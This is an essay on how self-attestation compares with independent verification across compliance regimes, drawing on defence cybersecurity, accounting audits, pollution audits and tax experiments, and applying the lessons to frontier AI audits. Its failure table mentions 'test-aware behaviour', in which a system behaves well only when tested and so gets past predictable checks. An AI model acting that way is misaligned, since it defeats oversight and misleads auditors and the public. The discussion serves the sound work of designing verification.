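# Self-attestation and independent verification: what compliance regimes show, and what it means for frontier AI

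## What self-attestation and independent verification mean

Self-attestation is an organisation's own formal statement that it meets a requirement. Independent verification is a check of that statement by someone outside the organisation who has the power to reach a different conclusion. Governments rely on both to find out whether companies secure their computers, keep honest books and sell safe products. They now face the same choice between the two for the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

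US defence contracting has used both self-attestation and independent verification for the same list of requirements, which makes them easy to compare. To hold sensitive but unclassified drawings, a company that makes fighter jet parts must meet 110 security requirements, on matters such as who can log in and how visitors move around the building. The Pentagon checks this through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, whose rules appear in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), part of the online edition of US federal regulations. On the self-assessment route, the company's own staff go through the list. The maximum score is 110, and each unmet requirement takes off a fixed number of points, so the score can fall below zero. The company then enters its score in a government database, and one of its senior officials affirms that the requirements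 are in place and will stay in place.

On the other route, the company hires an approved outside assessor, which sends at least two certified people to examine the same 110 requirements using the same scoring. The assessor submits the total score, a finding for every objective under each requirement, the names of the people who did the work, and a list of the evidence files with a digital fingerprint of each, which would change if anyone later altered the file. Others could later reconstruct more of the assessment from this record than they could from a self-assessment. The company's senior official then signs the same kind of affirmation.

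Under DFARS's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), a standard defence contract clause, the Pentagon gave a contractor's assessment of its own cybersecurity a confidence level of "Low", "because it is a self-generated score". An assessment by government staff earned "Medium" or "High", depending on how thorough it was. A later rewrite removed self-assessments from the clause and left them to CMMC, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. A scrupulous company's low-confidence score may well be more accurate than a hurried assessor's, but an official reading the scores cannot tell which companies were scrupulous.

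### Who attests to what

The usual international vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), an ISO/IEC standard that its publishers confirmed as current in 2025. It classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, an organisation examines itself or its own product, or has a consultant do so on its behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the outcome, as when a buyer audits a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

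Attestation is the final step, when someone issues a statement that the requirements are met. ISO/IEC calls a first party's attestation a declaration and a third party's a certification, so the common phrase "self-certification" is a contradiction in ISO/IEC's terms. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent.

Government inspection fits this scheme awkwardly. ISO/IEC lists regulators who protect the public among the parties with a user interest, so an inspector's visit falls into the same class as a customer's audit. But who chooses and pays the assessor matters more for judging how far to trust a result. A company usually chooses and pays a third-party assessor, but it does neither with a government inspector. Independent verification includes both kinds of assessment, but there is no reason to expect them to miss the same things.

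Under ISO/IEC's definitions, a verifier can also be independent without being impartial. Independence means freedom from another party's control or authority, while impartiality can mean freedom from conflicts of interest. An assessment firm that earns a third of its income from one client can be formally independent of that client and still have a strong reason to assess it leniently.

### The standard, the check and the penalty

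Arguments about compliance often conflate the standard, the check that an organisation meets it, and the penalty for a false answer. In 2026 the Pentagon changed the check but kept the standard. On 13 July it suspended the phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme that would have introduced outside assessments more widely from November. According to *About CMMC*, published by the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), contractors must still protect the same information and assess themselves against the same requirements, and the government will carry out selected assessments of its own. Under the department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, officials may not require more than self-assessment in new contracts and must remove third-party assessment requirements from existing ones.

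The pause changed how compliance is checked but left the security standard in place. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that small contractors had complained about cost, and that over half of those who answered the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause. The pause saves these contractors the assessor's fee, but it should not save them the cost of the required security measures. A contractor that saves money on those measures would have failed the assessment, which was meant to catch such cases.

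ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, so any penalty has to come from a contract or a statute. Under the CMMC rule, if government assessors later find that a contractor falls short, their result overrides the earlier status, the usual contract remedies apply, and the company cannot win new contracts at that level until it earns a new status. This is true whether the earlier score came from the contractor or an outside assessor. A false claim can also lead to a fraud suit.

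Distinguishing between the standard, the check and the penalty helps avoid blaming the wrong one. If a contractor meets all 110 requirements and an attacker still steals its drawings in a way that none of them addresses, the standard was weak, and a better assessor would not have helped. If a contractor is caught lying about its score but keeps its contracts, the check worked and the penalty failed.

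### Five choices that separate one regime from another

It is tempting to treat self-attestation and verification as a switch with two positions. Real regimes differ by degree, along at least five choices.

Checks differ in who does them. The checker may be someone who built the system, a separate internal team, a private assessor or a government official. A closely related question is who picks and pays the checker. CMMC bars people from assessing a company that they helped to prepare for assessment within the previous three years. This removes one conflict of interest, but the company still pays its assessor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for AI auditors to disclose their financial relationships with developers and for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

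How much a checker is allowed to see probably deserves more attention than it gets. Under the old defence contract clause, government staff doing a "Medium" assessment read the documents and talked to the contractor. For a "High" assessment, they also had the contractor demonstrate that the measures in its security plan were in place. The scope of the examination matters too, and in CMMC the contractor specifies, within the rules, which of its systems are in scope. Brundage and colleagues base a four-step scale for AI audits on much the same idea. On the lowest step, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and on the highest they could rule out material deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice on the lowest step and judged the top two not yet feasible.

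How often the check recurs also matters. A CMMC assessment at the 110-requirement level is valid for three years, and the company affirms its compliance each year. Even a certified contractor is therefore self-attesting between outside assessments. SC Media reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, has said the programme should depend less on assessments at a single point in time. The problem is worse for AI systems, because developers change them constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks.

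Finally, someone has to oversee the assessors. In CMMC, a single body accredits them. Other accreditation bodies review that body's competence, the Pentagon can review its decisions, and government staff test the security of the assessors' computers. In US company accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects audit firms, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

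The table compares five regimes on these choices. FedRAMP is the programme through which US federal agencies approve cloud services. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 governs, among other things, how listed American companies vouch for the controls behind their accounts. EU conformity assessment is the procedure behind the CE mark on products, and its private assessors are called "notified bodies". A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will then apply.

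| Regime | Who checks | Who picks and pays | What the checker may see | How often | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC | Contractor; outside assessor or government for sensitive work (largely suspended since July 2026) | Contractor, except for government assessments | Systems and evidence within the stated scope | Every one to three years, with yearly affirmation | Accreditation body and Pentagon |
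| FedRAMP | Usually an outside assessor, then government reviewers | Cloud provider | Documents, systems and test results | Yearly, with monitoring in between | Accreditation body and FedRAMP office |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Management; also an outside auditor at larger companies | Company, through its board's audit committee | Books, controls and staff | Yearly | PCAOB |
| EU conformity assessment | Manufacturer; notified body for many riskier products | Manufacturer | Technical file; for some products also samples or the factory | Before sale; later checks for some products | National authorities |
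| Frontier safety frameworks | Developer; some outside testers | Mostly the developer; government institutes fund their own work | Whatever the developer agrees to show | Mostly the developer's choice, often around major releases | No established accreditation body |

In all five regimes, a private assessor normally works for the company it assesses. Verifiers that the company did not choose are the exception, and they are almost always governments. The frontier AI line stands out because so many of its entries depend on the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments.

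Most regimes use both self-attestation and independent verification, and reserve independent verification, which costs more, for cases where a failure would do more harm. Under the CMMC rule, contractors with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet 110 requirements, and either assess themselves or use an outside assessor. Those on the most critical programmes must meet 24 further requirements and are assessed by a government team. Pentagon programme managers choose the level by weighing, among other things, how critical the mission is and what an attacker could do with the information. European product rules divide products on similar grounds. Sarbanes-Oxley divides companies largely by size, a cruder measure that still tracks how much money investors stand to lose.

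### Why a fair comparison is hard

Checking the riskier cases is sensible, but it makes the two arrangements hard to compare. In an invented example, a thousand contractors with routine work attest for themselves, and 50 of them have serious security gaps. Another thousand do sensitive work on more complicated systems, and 200 of them have serious gaps. Assessors examine this second group and get the gaps fixed at half of those 200 companies, leaving 100. Certification has halved the number of companies with serious gaps, but there are still twice as many among the certified companies as among the self-attested ones. Someone who only counts failures may conclude that certification makes security worse.

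When outside checks are voluntary, the bias can go in the opposite direction. The companies that invite an assessor are likely to be those with the least to hide, so they would look better than the rest even if the assessor did nothing. Much outside testing of frontier AI developers has been voluntary.

A separate difficulty is that undetected failures leave no record. A false self-attestation looks exactly like a true one unless someone re-examines it, so a regime may have few known violations because companies are honest or because nobody is inspecting them. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors' self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted their accuracy. The higher scores could come from better security or from more generous marking, and someone would have to check the contractors'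 security to find out which.

A check can also work without finding any problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer who expects outside review may invest in stronger safeguards beforehand. If so, an assessor might report no problems because the developer, expecting the review, had already prevented them. The assessor might equally have missed problems through incompetence, or kept quiet about them to avoid upsetting a client.

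No single kind of evidence avoids all of these problems. Theory can predict what each arrangement should miss, given what the company and the checker know and what each stands to gain. Randomised experiments assign checks by chance, which keeps riskier firms from being concentrated in one group, but they are rare and their settings can be remote from a defence contractor or an AI laboratory. Natural experiments use accidents of the rules, such as a size threshold that exempts one company from an audit but not a nearly identical one just above it. Re-inspections and product tests measure errors most directly, by re-examining companies or products that have already passed. They give an error rate for the whole group only if the choice of what to re-examine was close to random, and inspectors with limited budgets tend to go where they already suspect something. Case reports and lawsuits give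 the fullest account of how a false statement came about and who knew, but they cover only the statements that came to light, so they are a poor guide to how common false statements are.

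## What theory predicts each arrangement will miss

Economists usually analyse rule-breaking by firms with a model that Gary Becker published in 1968 to explain crime. A would-be offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected loss, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, applies the model to pollution rules: a firm complies if the cost of complying is no greater than the probability of inspection times the fine. By the same logic, a firm will sign a false statement of compliance when

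gain from the false statement > probability of detection × penalty.

The gain includes the money the firm saves on the missing measures and the profit on any contract it would otherwise lose. Doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of detection and is much cheaper, because inspectors cost more than fines do. Becker's argument favours rare checks and very high penalties, but no firm can pay more than it owns. Heyes cites evidence that large American corporations have moved their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limits what a court can take. Once the penalty reaches the most a firm can pay, only better detection will deter more firms.

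### Why self-reports still need inspectors

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added confession to this model. A firm that admits a violation pays a smaller but certain sanction, and the authority does not inspect it. A firm that stays silent may be inspected, and pays the full penalty if the inspector finds the violation. A firm will therefore confess only if the certain sanction is no larger than the probability of detection times the full penalty. With a $9m penalty and a 10% chance of detection, that limit is $0.9m.

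Self-reporting reduces the number of inspections an authority needs to make. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms have violated a rule and that the authority inspects one firm in ten. Without confessions, it makes 100 inspections. If the 400 violators confess, it needs to inspect only one in ten of the other 600, or 60 firms, and breaking the rule still costs a firm the same on average.

The saving depends on the threat of inspection. If the authority never inspects anyone, a firm that stays silent risks nothing, so no firm will pay anything to confess. Kaplow and Shavell prove that the best probability of inspection is always above zero under self-reporting, though it can be zero without self-reporting if inspections are expensive enough.

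They also show that the authority should most often inspect the firms that report no violation. Under self-attestation, those are the firms with perfect scores. In the model, every guilty firm confesses, so inspectors visit only innocent ones. If the inspections stopped, the guilty firms would stop confessing. A budget office that saw years of inspections find no violations might well cut them.

Self-attestation regimes often give firms little reason to be candid. A defence contractor that admits to a poor security score may lose work worth far more than the penalty it can expect for exaggerating. Kaplow and Shavell thought the penalty reductions actually offered were often too small to persuade firms to confess.

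Arun Malik's 1993 model, which Heyes summarises, is less favourable to self-reporting because it assumes that punishing firms is costly and that monitoring is unreliable. Regulators who require self-reports then audit less often but punish more often, so the overall benefit depends on whether the savings on audits exceed the added cost of punishment. Cheaper enforcement does not necessarily mean more compliance. *Self-reporting and Market Structure* (Rablen and Samuel, 2021) models a regulator that weighs the harm firms do against the cost of preventing it. If a large firm costs no more to audit than a small one, self-reporting leads this regulator to aim for higher compliance in competitive markets and lower compliance in concentrated ones. If audit costs rise with firm size, the result reverses.

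### Finding a breach and reporting it

With an outside assessor, the probability of detection has two parts. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both "discover a breach in the client's accounting system" and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, call this one of the two most cited definitions. It amounts to a product:

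audit quality = chance of finding a breach × chance of reporting it once found.

An auditor's chance of finding a breach depends on its skill, time and access, while its chance of reporting the breach depends on what it stands to lose by doing so. Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, set out DeAngelo's account of that loss. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business. Competing auditors bid below cost to win the client and recover the money through later fees. The auditor loses those fees if the client leaves early, so a threat to leave can pressure it to keep quiet. But its other clients may leave if they learn that it did. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent because they have more clients to lose.

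Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. Their objection weakens the explanation for low opening bids, but an auditor who makes any profit from a client still has a reason to keep that client.

Some early evidence suggested that large auditors did not give in to this pressure. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, examined local offices of the five biggest accounting firms, because losing one client can hurt an office much more than the whole firm. They looked at which of 2,439 American companies that were losing money or running short of cash received a warning from their auditor that they might not survive the year. The companies that mattered most to an office were more likely to get a warning. Reynolds and Francis concluded that auditors were stricter with important clients because they feared for their reputation. However,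 the method assumes that auditors were objective about smaller clients, so it cannot show that they were strict enough with everyone.

Deterrence theory also applies to the auditor, which weighs the fees it keeps by staying silent against the chance and consequences of exposure. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misstated accounts, or 17%. Some of the auditors it did not charge were probably blameless, but a dishonest auditor could reasonably expect to escape charges even if the client's misstatement came out.

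A firm that chooses its assessor can also get a false pass without corrupting anybody. This can happen with credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay and are usually paid for by the borrower. In a model by the economists Skreta and Veldkamp, every agency gives an unbiased forecast, but the borrower can shop around and publish the most flattering one. If the asset is simple, the agencies largely agree, so shopping around makes little difference. The more complex the asset is, the more the forecasts differ, and the more the highest one overstates the asset's value.

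The same arithmetic applies to security assessments. Suppose that each assessor has a 70% chance of finding a serious gap, reports everything it finds, and makes mistakes independently of the others. If a firm can try three assessors and hide the failed assessments, the chance that all three catch the gap is 34%. If the system is more complicated and each assessor has a 50% chance, the chance that all three catch it is 12.5%. Requiring assessors to disclose every assessment they begin would remove much of the firm's advantage from trying several.

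Both mechanisms predict that assessors will do better if the firm does not choose or pay them. Economists later tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### A worked example

Suppose a false attestation gains a firm $2m and the penalty is $9m. Lying stops paying once the probability of detection exceeds 2/9, or about 22%.

In this example, lying gains a company $2m and carries a $9m penalty if exposed. Under self-attestation with a 2% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $180,000, so lying is profitable and would remain so unless the penalty exceeded $100m. An auditor who finds 70% of breaches and reports 90% of those raises detection to 63% and the expected penalty to $5.67m, which makes lying unprofitable. If an equally skilled auditor reports only 30% of the breaches it finds, detection is 21% and the expected penalty is $1.89m, so lying is still slightly profitable.

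Auditors also screen out non-compliant firms. Suppose 1,000 firms seek approval, 400 of them are non-compliant, and the auditor never fails a compliant firm.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Non-compliant firms approved | Share of approved firms that are non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation, no check before approval | 2% (after approval) | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Auditor who reports 90% of what it finds | 63% | 148 of 748 | about 20% |
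| Auditor who reports 30% of what it finds | 21% | 316 of 916 | about 34% |

Even the lenient auditor improves on self-attestation here, but someone who assumes that a firm it certifies is sound will be wrong about a third of the time.

These shares assume that every firm applies whatever the risk, so they leave out deterrence. Suppose instead that 300 of the 400 non-compliant firms know they fall short and don't apply to the stricter auditor. The 100 that are unaware still apply, and 37 of them pass, so only about 6% of approved firms are non-compliant. The lenient auditor deters nobody, so its share stays at 34%. Most of the stricter auditor's value now comes from the firms that don't apply.

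Two of the example's assumptions make auditors look more effective than they are. The first is that a bad report costs the firm the full $9m. A firm that could quietly fix the problem and apply again would lose far less, and auditors would have to catch many more false statements to deter it. The second is that auditors never raise false alarms. Real auditors do, and Kaplow and Shavell show that false alarms weaken deterrence, because a firm that may be punished even if it complies gains less by complying.

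### Seven ways for a false assurance to survive

The worked example is mainly about lying, but a statement of compliance can mislead in other ways. The table lists seven kinds of failure and what the theory, extended with some common sense, predicts for each arrangement.

| Failure | Self-attestation | Assessor whom the firm hires | Government inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error: the signer believes a false statement | Misses it | Catches much of it | Catches much of it |
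| Concealment: the signer knows that the statement is false | Misses it unless exposure is likely | Catches what the firm cannot hide | Catches more, if free to choose where to look |
| Scope gap: the problem lies outside what the assessment covers | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, unless the inspector sets the scope |
| Drift: compliance lapses between assessments | Can catch it early, if the firm keeps looking and reports it | Misses it until the next visit | Misses it until the next visit |
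| Test-aware behaviour: the product or system behaves well only under test | Misses it if the firm relies on the same test | Misses it if the test is predictable | Misses it if the test is predictable |
| Weak standard: full compliance does not prevent the harm | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Captured checker: the assessor finds a problem and keeps quiet | No outside checker to capture | The main weakness | Possible, through bribery or other pressure |

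An outside assessor should have the clearest advantage in catching honest errors. The firm has nothing to hide, so it will cooperate, and the assessor may notice what the firm's own staff have misread. The assessor has less of an advantage in catching concealment, because the firm is working against it. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence of firms that made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. Heyes's later survey discusses one method, in which a factory builds clean but useless sections to dilute the inspector's sample. If one waste outlet in 20 is illegal and the inspector tests five, the chance of finding it is 25%. Adding 20 clean outlets cuts that chance to 12.5%.

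In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections encourage firms to invest in this kind of obstruction, while more thorough inspections discourage it. Regulators facing firms that can hide violations should therefore make fewer, more thorough visits. But detecting drift requires frequent visits. An early White House study cited by Heyes estimated that 65% of industrial sites broke air pollution limits, but that sites were in violation only 11% of the time. An inspector who visited on a random day would usually have missed the violations, however thorough the visit.

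Drift is the one failure for which self-reporting has a natural advantage, because the firm is there every day. In a model by Sun, described by the business school ESMT Berlin, the regulator tries to use this advantage by paying firms to disclose a new violation promptly, and the payment shrinks with each day since the last inspection. Harsh fines can discourage disclosure. In a model by Livernois and McKenna, which Heyes summarises, a pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged, and a firm that reports this has to plug it back in. If the fine for the lapse is too high, firms don't report it and more machines stay off.

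The quality of the assessor hardly matters for a scope gap, because no assessor can find problems in a system that nobody examines. A firm that chooses which systems are assessed has a reason to leave out its worst ones. Test-aware behaviour is harder to deal with, because the examiner looks at the right system but sees unrepresentative behaviour. Unannounced visits and observation of the system in ordinary use should help, whoever carries them out.

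Government inspectors do not depend on the firm for their fees, which removes the most obvious cause of capture. They can still be corrupted, however, so public inspection needs supervision too. Damania's *Environmental controls with corrupt bureaucrats* treats inspectors as self-interested people who may take bribes from the firms they monitor.

### Where the model breaks down

Firms often don't know whether they have broken the rules, though Kaplow and Shavell's main model assumes they do. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, mention an oil company that had to monitor 140,000 points for leaks at four facilities in Texas. They model a firm that must pay to investigate before it can fix anything, and whose findings make it easier for the regulator to catch it.

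Suppose a hidden fault does $1m of harm and costs $0.1m to find and $0.5m to fix. Society would want the firm to look for it, because the total cost of $0.6m is less than the harm. The regulator sets a fine of $2m. If the firm has investigated, the regulator has a 50% chance of discovering the fault, because the investigation leaves records. The expected fine is then $1m, equal to the harm, as it should be. If the firm has not investigated, the chance is only 20% and the expected fine is $0.4m. This is less than the $0.6m needed to find and fix the fault, so the firm prefers not to investigate.

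The Coors brewery in Colorado conducted a costly review of its own operations and found that spilled beer was producing illegal emissions. The state, which would never have found the violations by itself, then sought more than $1m in fines based on the company's disclosure. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest higher fines for firms that fail to investigate. Regulators can rarely observe how hard a firm has looked, but they could consider how the problem came to light and whether the firm disclosed or corrected it. Self-attestation has the same difficulty, because an official who has never looked can sign with little to fear if the penalty falls only on people who knowingly lie.

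The model also predicts violations by firms that in fact comply. Heyes reports that Connecticut's pollution regulators recorded 800 violations in an average year and penalised 21 of them, with an average penalty of $221. That comes to less than $6 per known violation, yet firms in such regimes comply most of the time. One explanation is that regulators forgive a first violation but threaten the offender with the maximum penalty for another, so offenders comply to avoid that penalty and to earn a return to more lenient treatment. Another is that some managers report honestly whatever the incentives. Either way, a 2% chance of exposure means that the penalty does little to deter false self-attestations, but it does not prove that most self-attestations are false.

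A more basic assumption is that the rule being enforced is the right one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm reports the harmful act itself, such as a toxic spill. A defence contractor reports on security requirements, which matter only because they make theft harder. If the list of requirements omits the route an attacker takes, better detection of violations and larger penalties could make the theft more likely, because contractors may move staff from unlisted risks to listed ones. Discovering the omission would require studying actual break-ins or hiring attackers who ignore the list.

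## Randomised and laboratory experiments on self-reports and auditors

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists tested whether it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure what they release into the air and water. The auditor visits three times a year and sends its readings to the plant and to the state's pollution regulator.

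### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants in Gujarat paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings, although the rules gave them good reasons to be honest. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

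The researchers worked with the regulator to study 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed 233 of them in a reformed system, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter received 35,000.

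Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants that hired their own auditors. For particulate air pollution, these auditors reported 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the legal limit and 7% above it. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered just under the limit because plants clean up only as far as the law requires, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

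The colleges also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Understating how clean a plant is does not help the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors reported narrow passes by default because this was cheaper than measuring properly. By DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, these auditors were failing to look for breaches as well as to report them.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants in the reformed system |
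|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants: how much more often auditors reported compliance than the colleges did | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The colleges found that 44% of readings at the plants with ordinary auditors broke the limit, so those auditors passed roughly two violations in three. Auditors under the reform passed about one in seven. Better audit firms don't explain the difference, because 15 of the 34 firms worked in both systems at once in the second year, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants where the reform applied.

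About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mostly because of cleaner waste water at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

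The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore risked much more from an honest audit than plants slightly over the limit did.

The experiment compared two kinds of outside assessor and had no group of plants that attested to their own pollution, so it cannot show how much either improves on self-attestation. An ordinary Gujarat audit may have improved on it very little, because some plants were paying for a report and not for measurements.

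### Choosing the auditor and paying the auditor

Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, and 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. Even with some repeat measurements, a reputation for leniency still brings in work if plants choose their own auditors.

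The study has some separate evidence on paying for accuracy. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the accuracy payments began. But everyone in that group became eligible at the same time, so another change at the turn of the year could have caused the jump.

*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, a laboratory experiment by Pensamiento and Valdés, separates the effect of a firm choosing its auditor from the effect of paying it. Volunteers played firms and auditors, and each auditor saw imperfect evidence of whether a firm's conduct was good or bad on matters such as its treatment of workers. Some firms both chose and paid their auditor, others paid an auditor they had not chosen, and the rest did neither. In the first study, auditors gave favourable reports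 74% of the time when the firm chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them, and 64% when it did neither, so payment alone did not make them more lenient.

Firms that could choose their auditor tended to pick lenient ones. In the experiment's online appendix, Pensamiento and Valdés report that auditors who had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time were chosen by the firm with first pick in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. In a second study, the overall differences were smaller and could have been chance, but when the evidence against a firm was strong, auditors were still clearly more lenient if the firm had chosen them. The players were about 20 years old on average. Every firm that chose its auditor also paid, so the experiment cannot show whether choice alone would have the same effect.

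Italy made a similar change nationwide. Mayors appointed the auditors of their towns' accounts until a 2011 reform replaced these appointments with random assignment. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the reform was part of a larger austerity package whose other provisions took effect immediately. Towns moved to the new system at different times, so researchers can separate the effect of random assignment from that of the rest of the package.

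Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they raised more tax. The improvement was greatest where auditors had been most at risk of capture, and it was also greater where the new auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli takes the latter result as a sign of a possible trade-off between bias and information. An auditor the mayor favours may be biased but know the town's finances well enough to notice things an impartial outsider might miss. These results concern the towns' finances, so they are only indirect evidence that the audits became more accurate.

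Brazil's audits come closer to comparing inspection with no inspection, because the government selected towns at random. Lauletta, Rossi and Ruzzier (2020) found that audited towns needed fewer employees to provide a given level of public services and hired more on merit. The changes came right away and lasted four to five years.

### Whether lenient auditors believe their own reports

In the economic model, a captured auditor knows about a breach and decides to keep quiet. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes that conflicts of interest often influence professionals without their noticing, which it calls "moral seduction". If so, heavier penalties for lying would achieve little, because the auditor sincerely believes the lenient answer.

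To test for this kind of bias, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five invented accounting problems to which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

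That is a modest gap, but the only difference between the groups was an imaginary client, and the auditors had reasons to guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. When the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

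A further experiment tested whether people could set a client's interests aside when paid to do so. In it, 112 members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. The advisers gave a public opinion of the company's value and then a private one, earning an extra $3 if the private figure was within $3m of an expert panel's estimate of $14m. Even the private valuations tended to favour the client. Moore and colleagues concluded that the advisers believed their biased figures.

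By contrast, Pensamiento and Valdés found that auditors chosen by a firm rated its practices no more likely to be good than other auditors did. But the chosen auditors were more willing to report good practices when they thought the firm was probably bad. They seem to have been returning the favour of being chosen.

The two results may differ because the tasks differ. Someone valuing a company from a packet of documents has more room for self-deception than someone who has just estimated the probability that a firm is bad. If so, sincere bias should matter most in assessments that depend on judgement, such as whether a company's response to a break-in was adequate. Not letting clients choose their auditors should reduce both sincere and deliberate leniency, whereas the threat of punishment should work mainly on auditors who know they are being lenient. In Gujarat, where auditors reported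 instrument readings, changing the incentives was enough to change what the same audit firms reported.

### Signing at the top of the form

Making people's own statements more honest would be much cheaper than checking them. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) appeared to have found a way to do this at almost no cost. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, they reported that people in laboratory and field experiments were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in, because the signature brought ethics to mind before the opportunity to cheat. Various government agencies moved the signature line to the top of their forms.

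Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included all five original authors, found no benefit from signing first in five new experiments with 4,559 participants (*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). They also found none when they repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with a large sample and an analysis plan registered in advance. In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence of fabricated data in the 2012 paper's field experiment. The journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021 (Mazar, 2023, *Living #100*, a public note on the paper's data).

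These replications tested where people sign. Other laboratory experiments have found that an explicit honesty pledge reduces cheating compared with no pledge, so the wording of an attestation may still matter a little. The signature of a defence contractor's senior official also identifies who is answerable if the statement turns out to be false.

### Danish taxpayers and independent data

In Denmark, employers, banks and others report their payments directly to the tax authority, which uses the figures to fill in much of the return before the taxpayer sees it. This leaves most people little to misreport. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them, without warning them before they filed, and did not audit the other half.

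An earlier version of the study, also called *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate comes to about 2%:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%.

The year after the audits, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees in both groups, warning some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. People who were warned declared more of the income that only they reported, but not more of the income that employers and banks had already reported, where there was almost nothing to correct.

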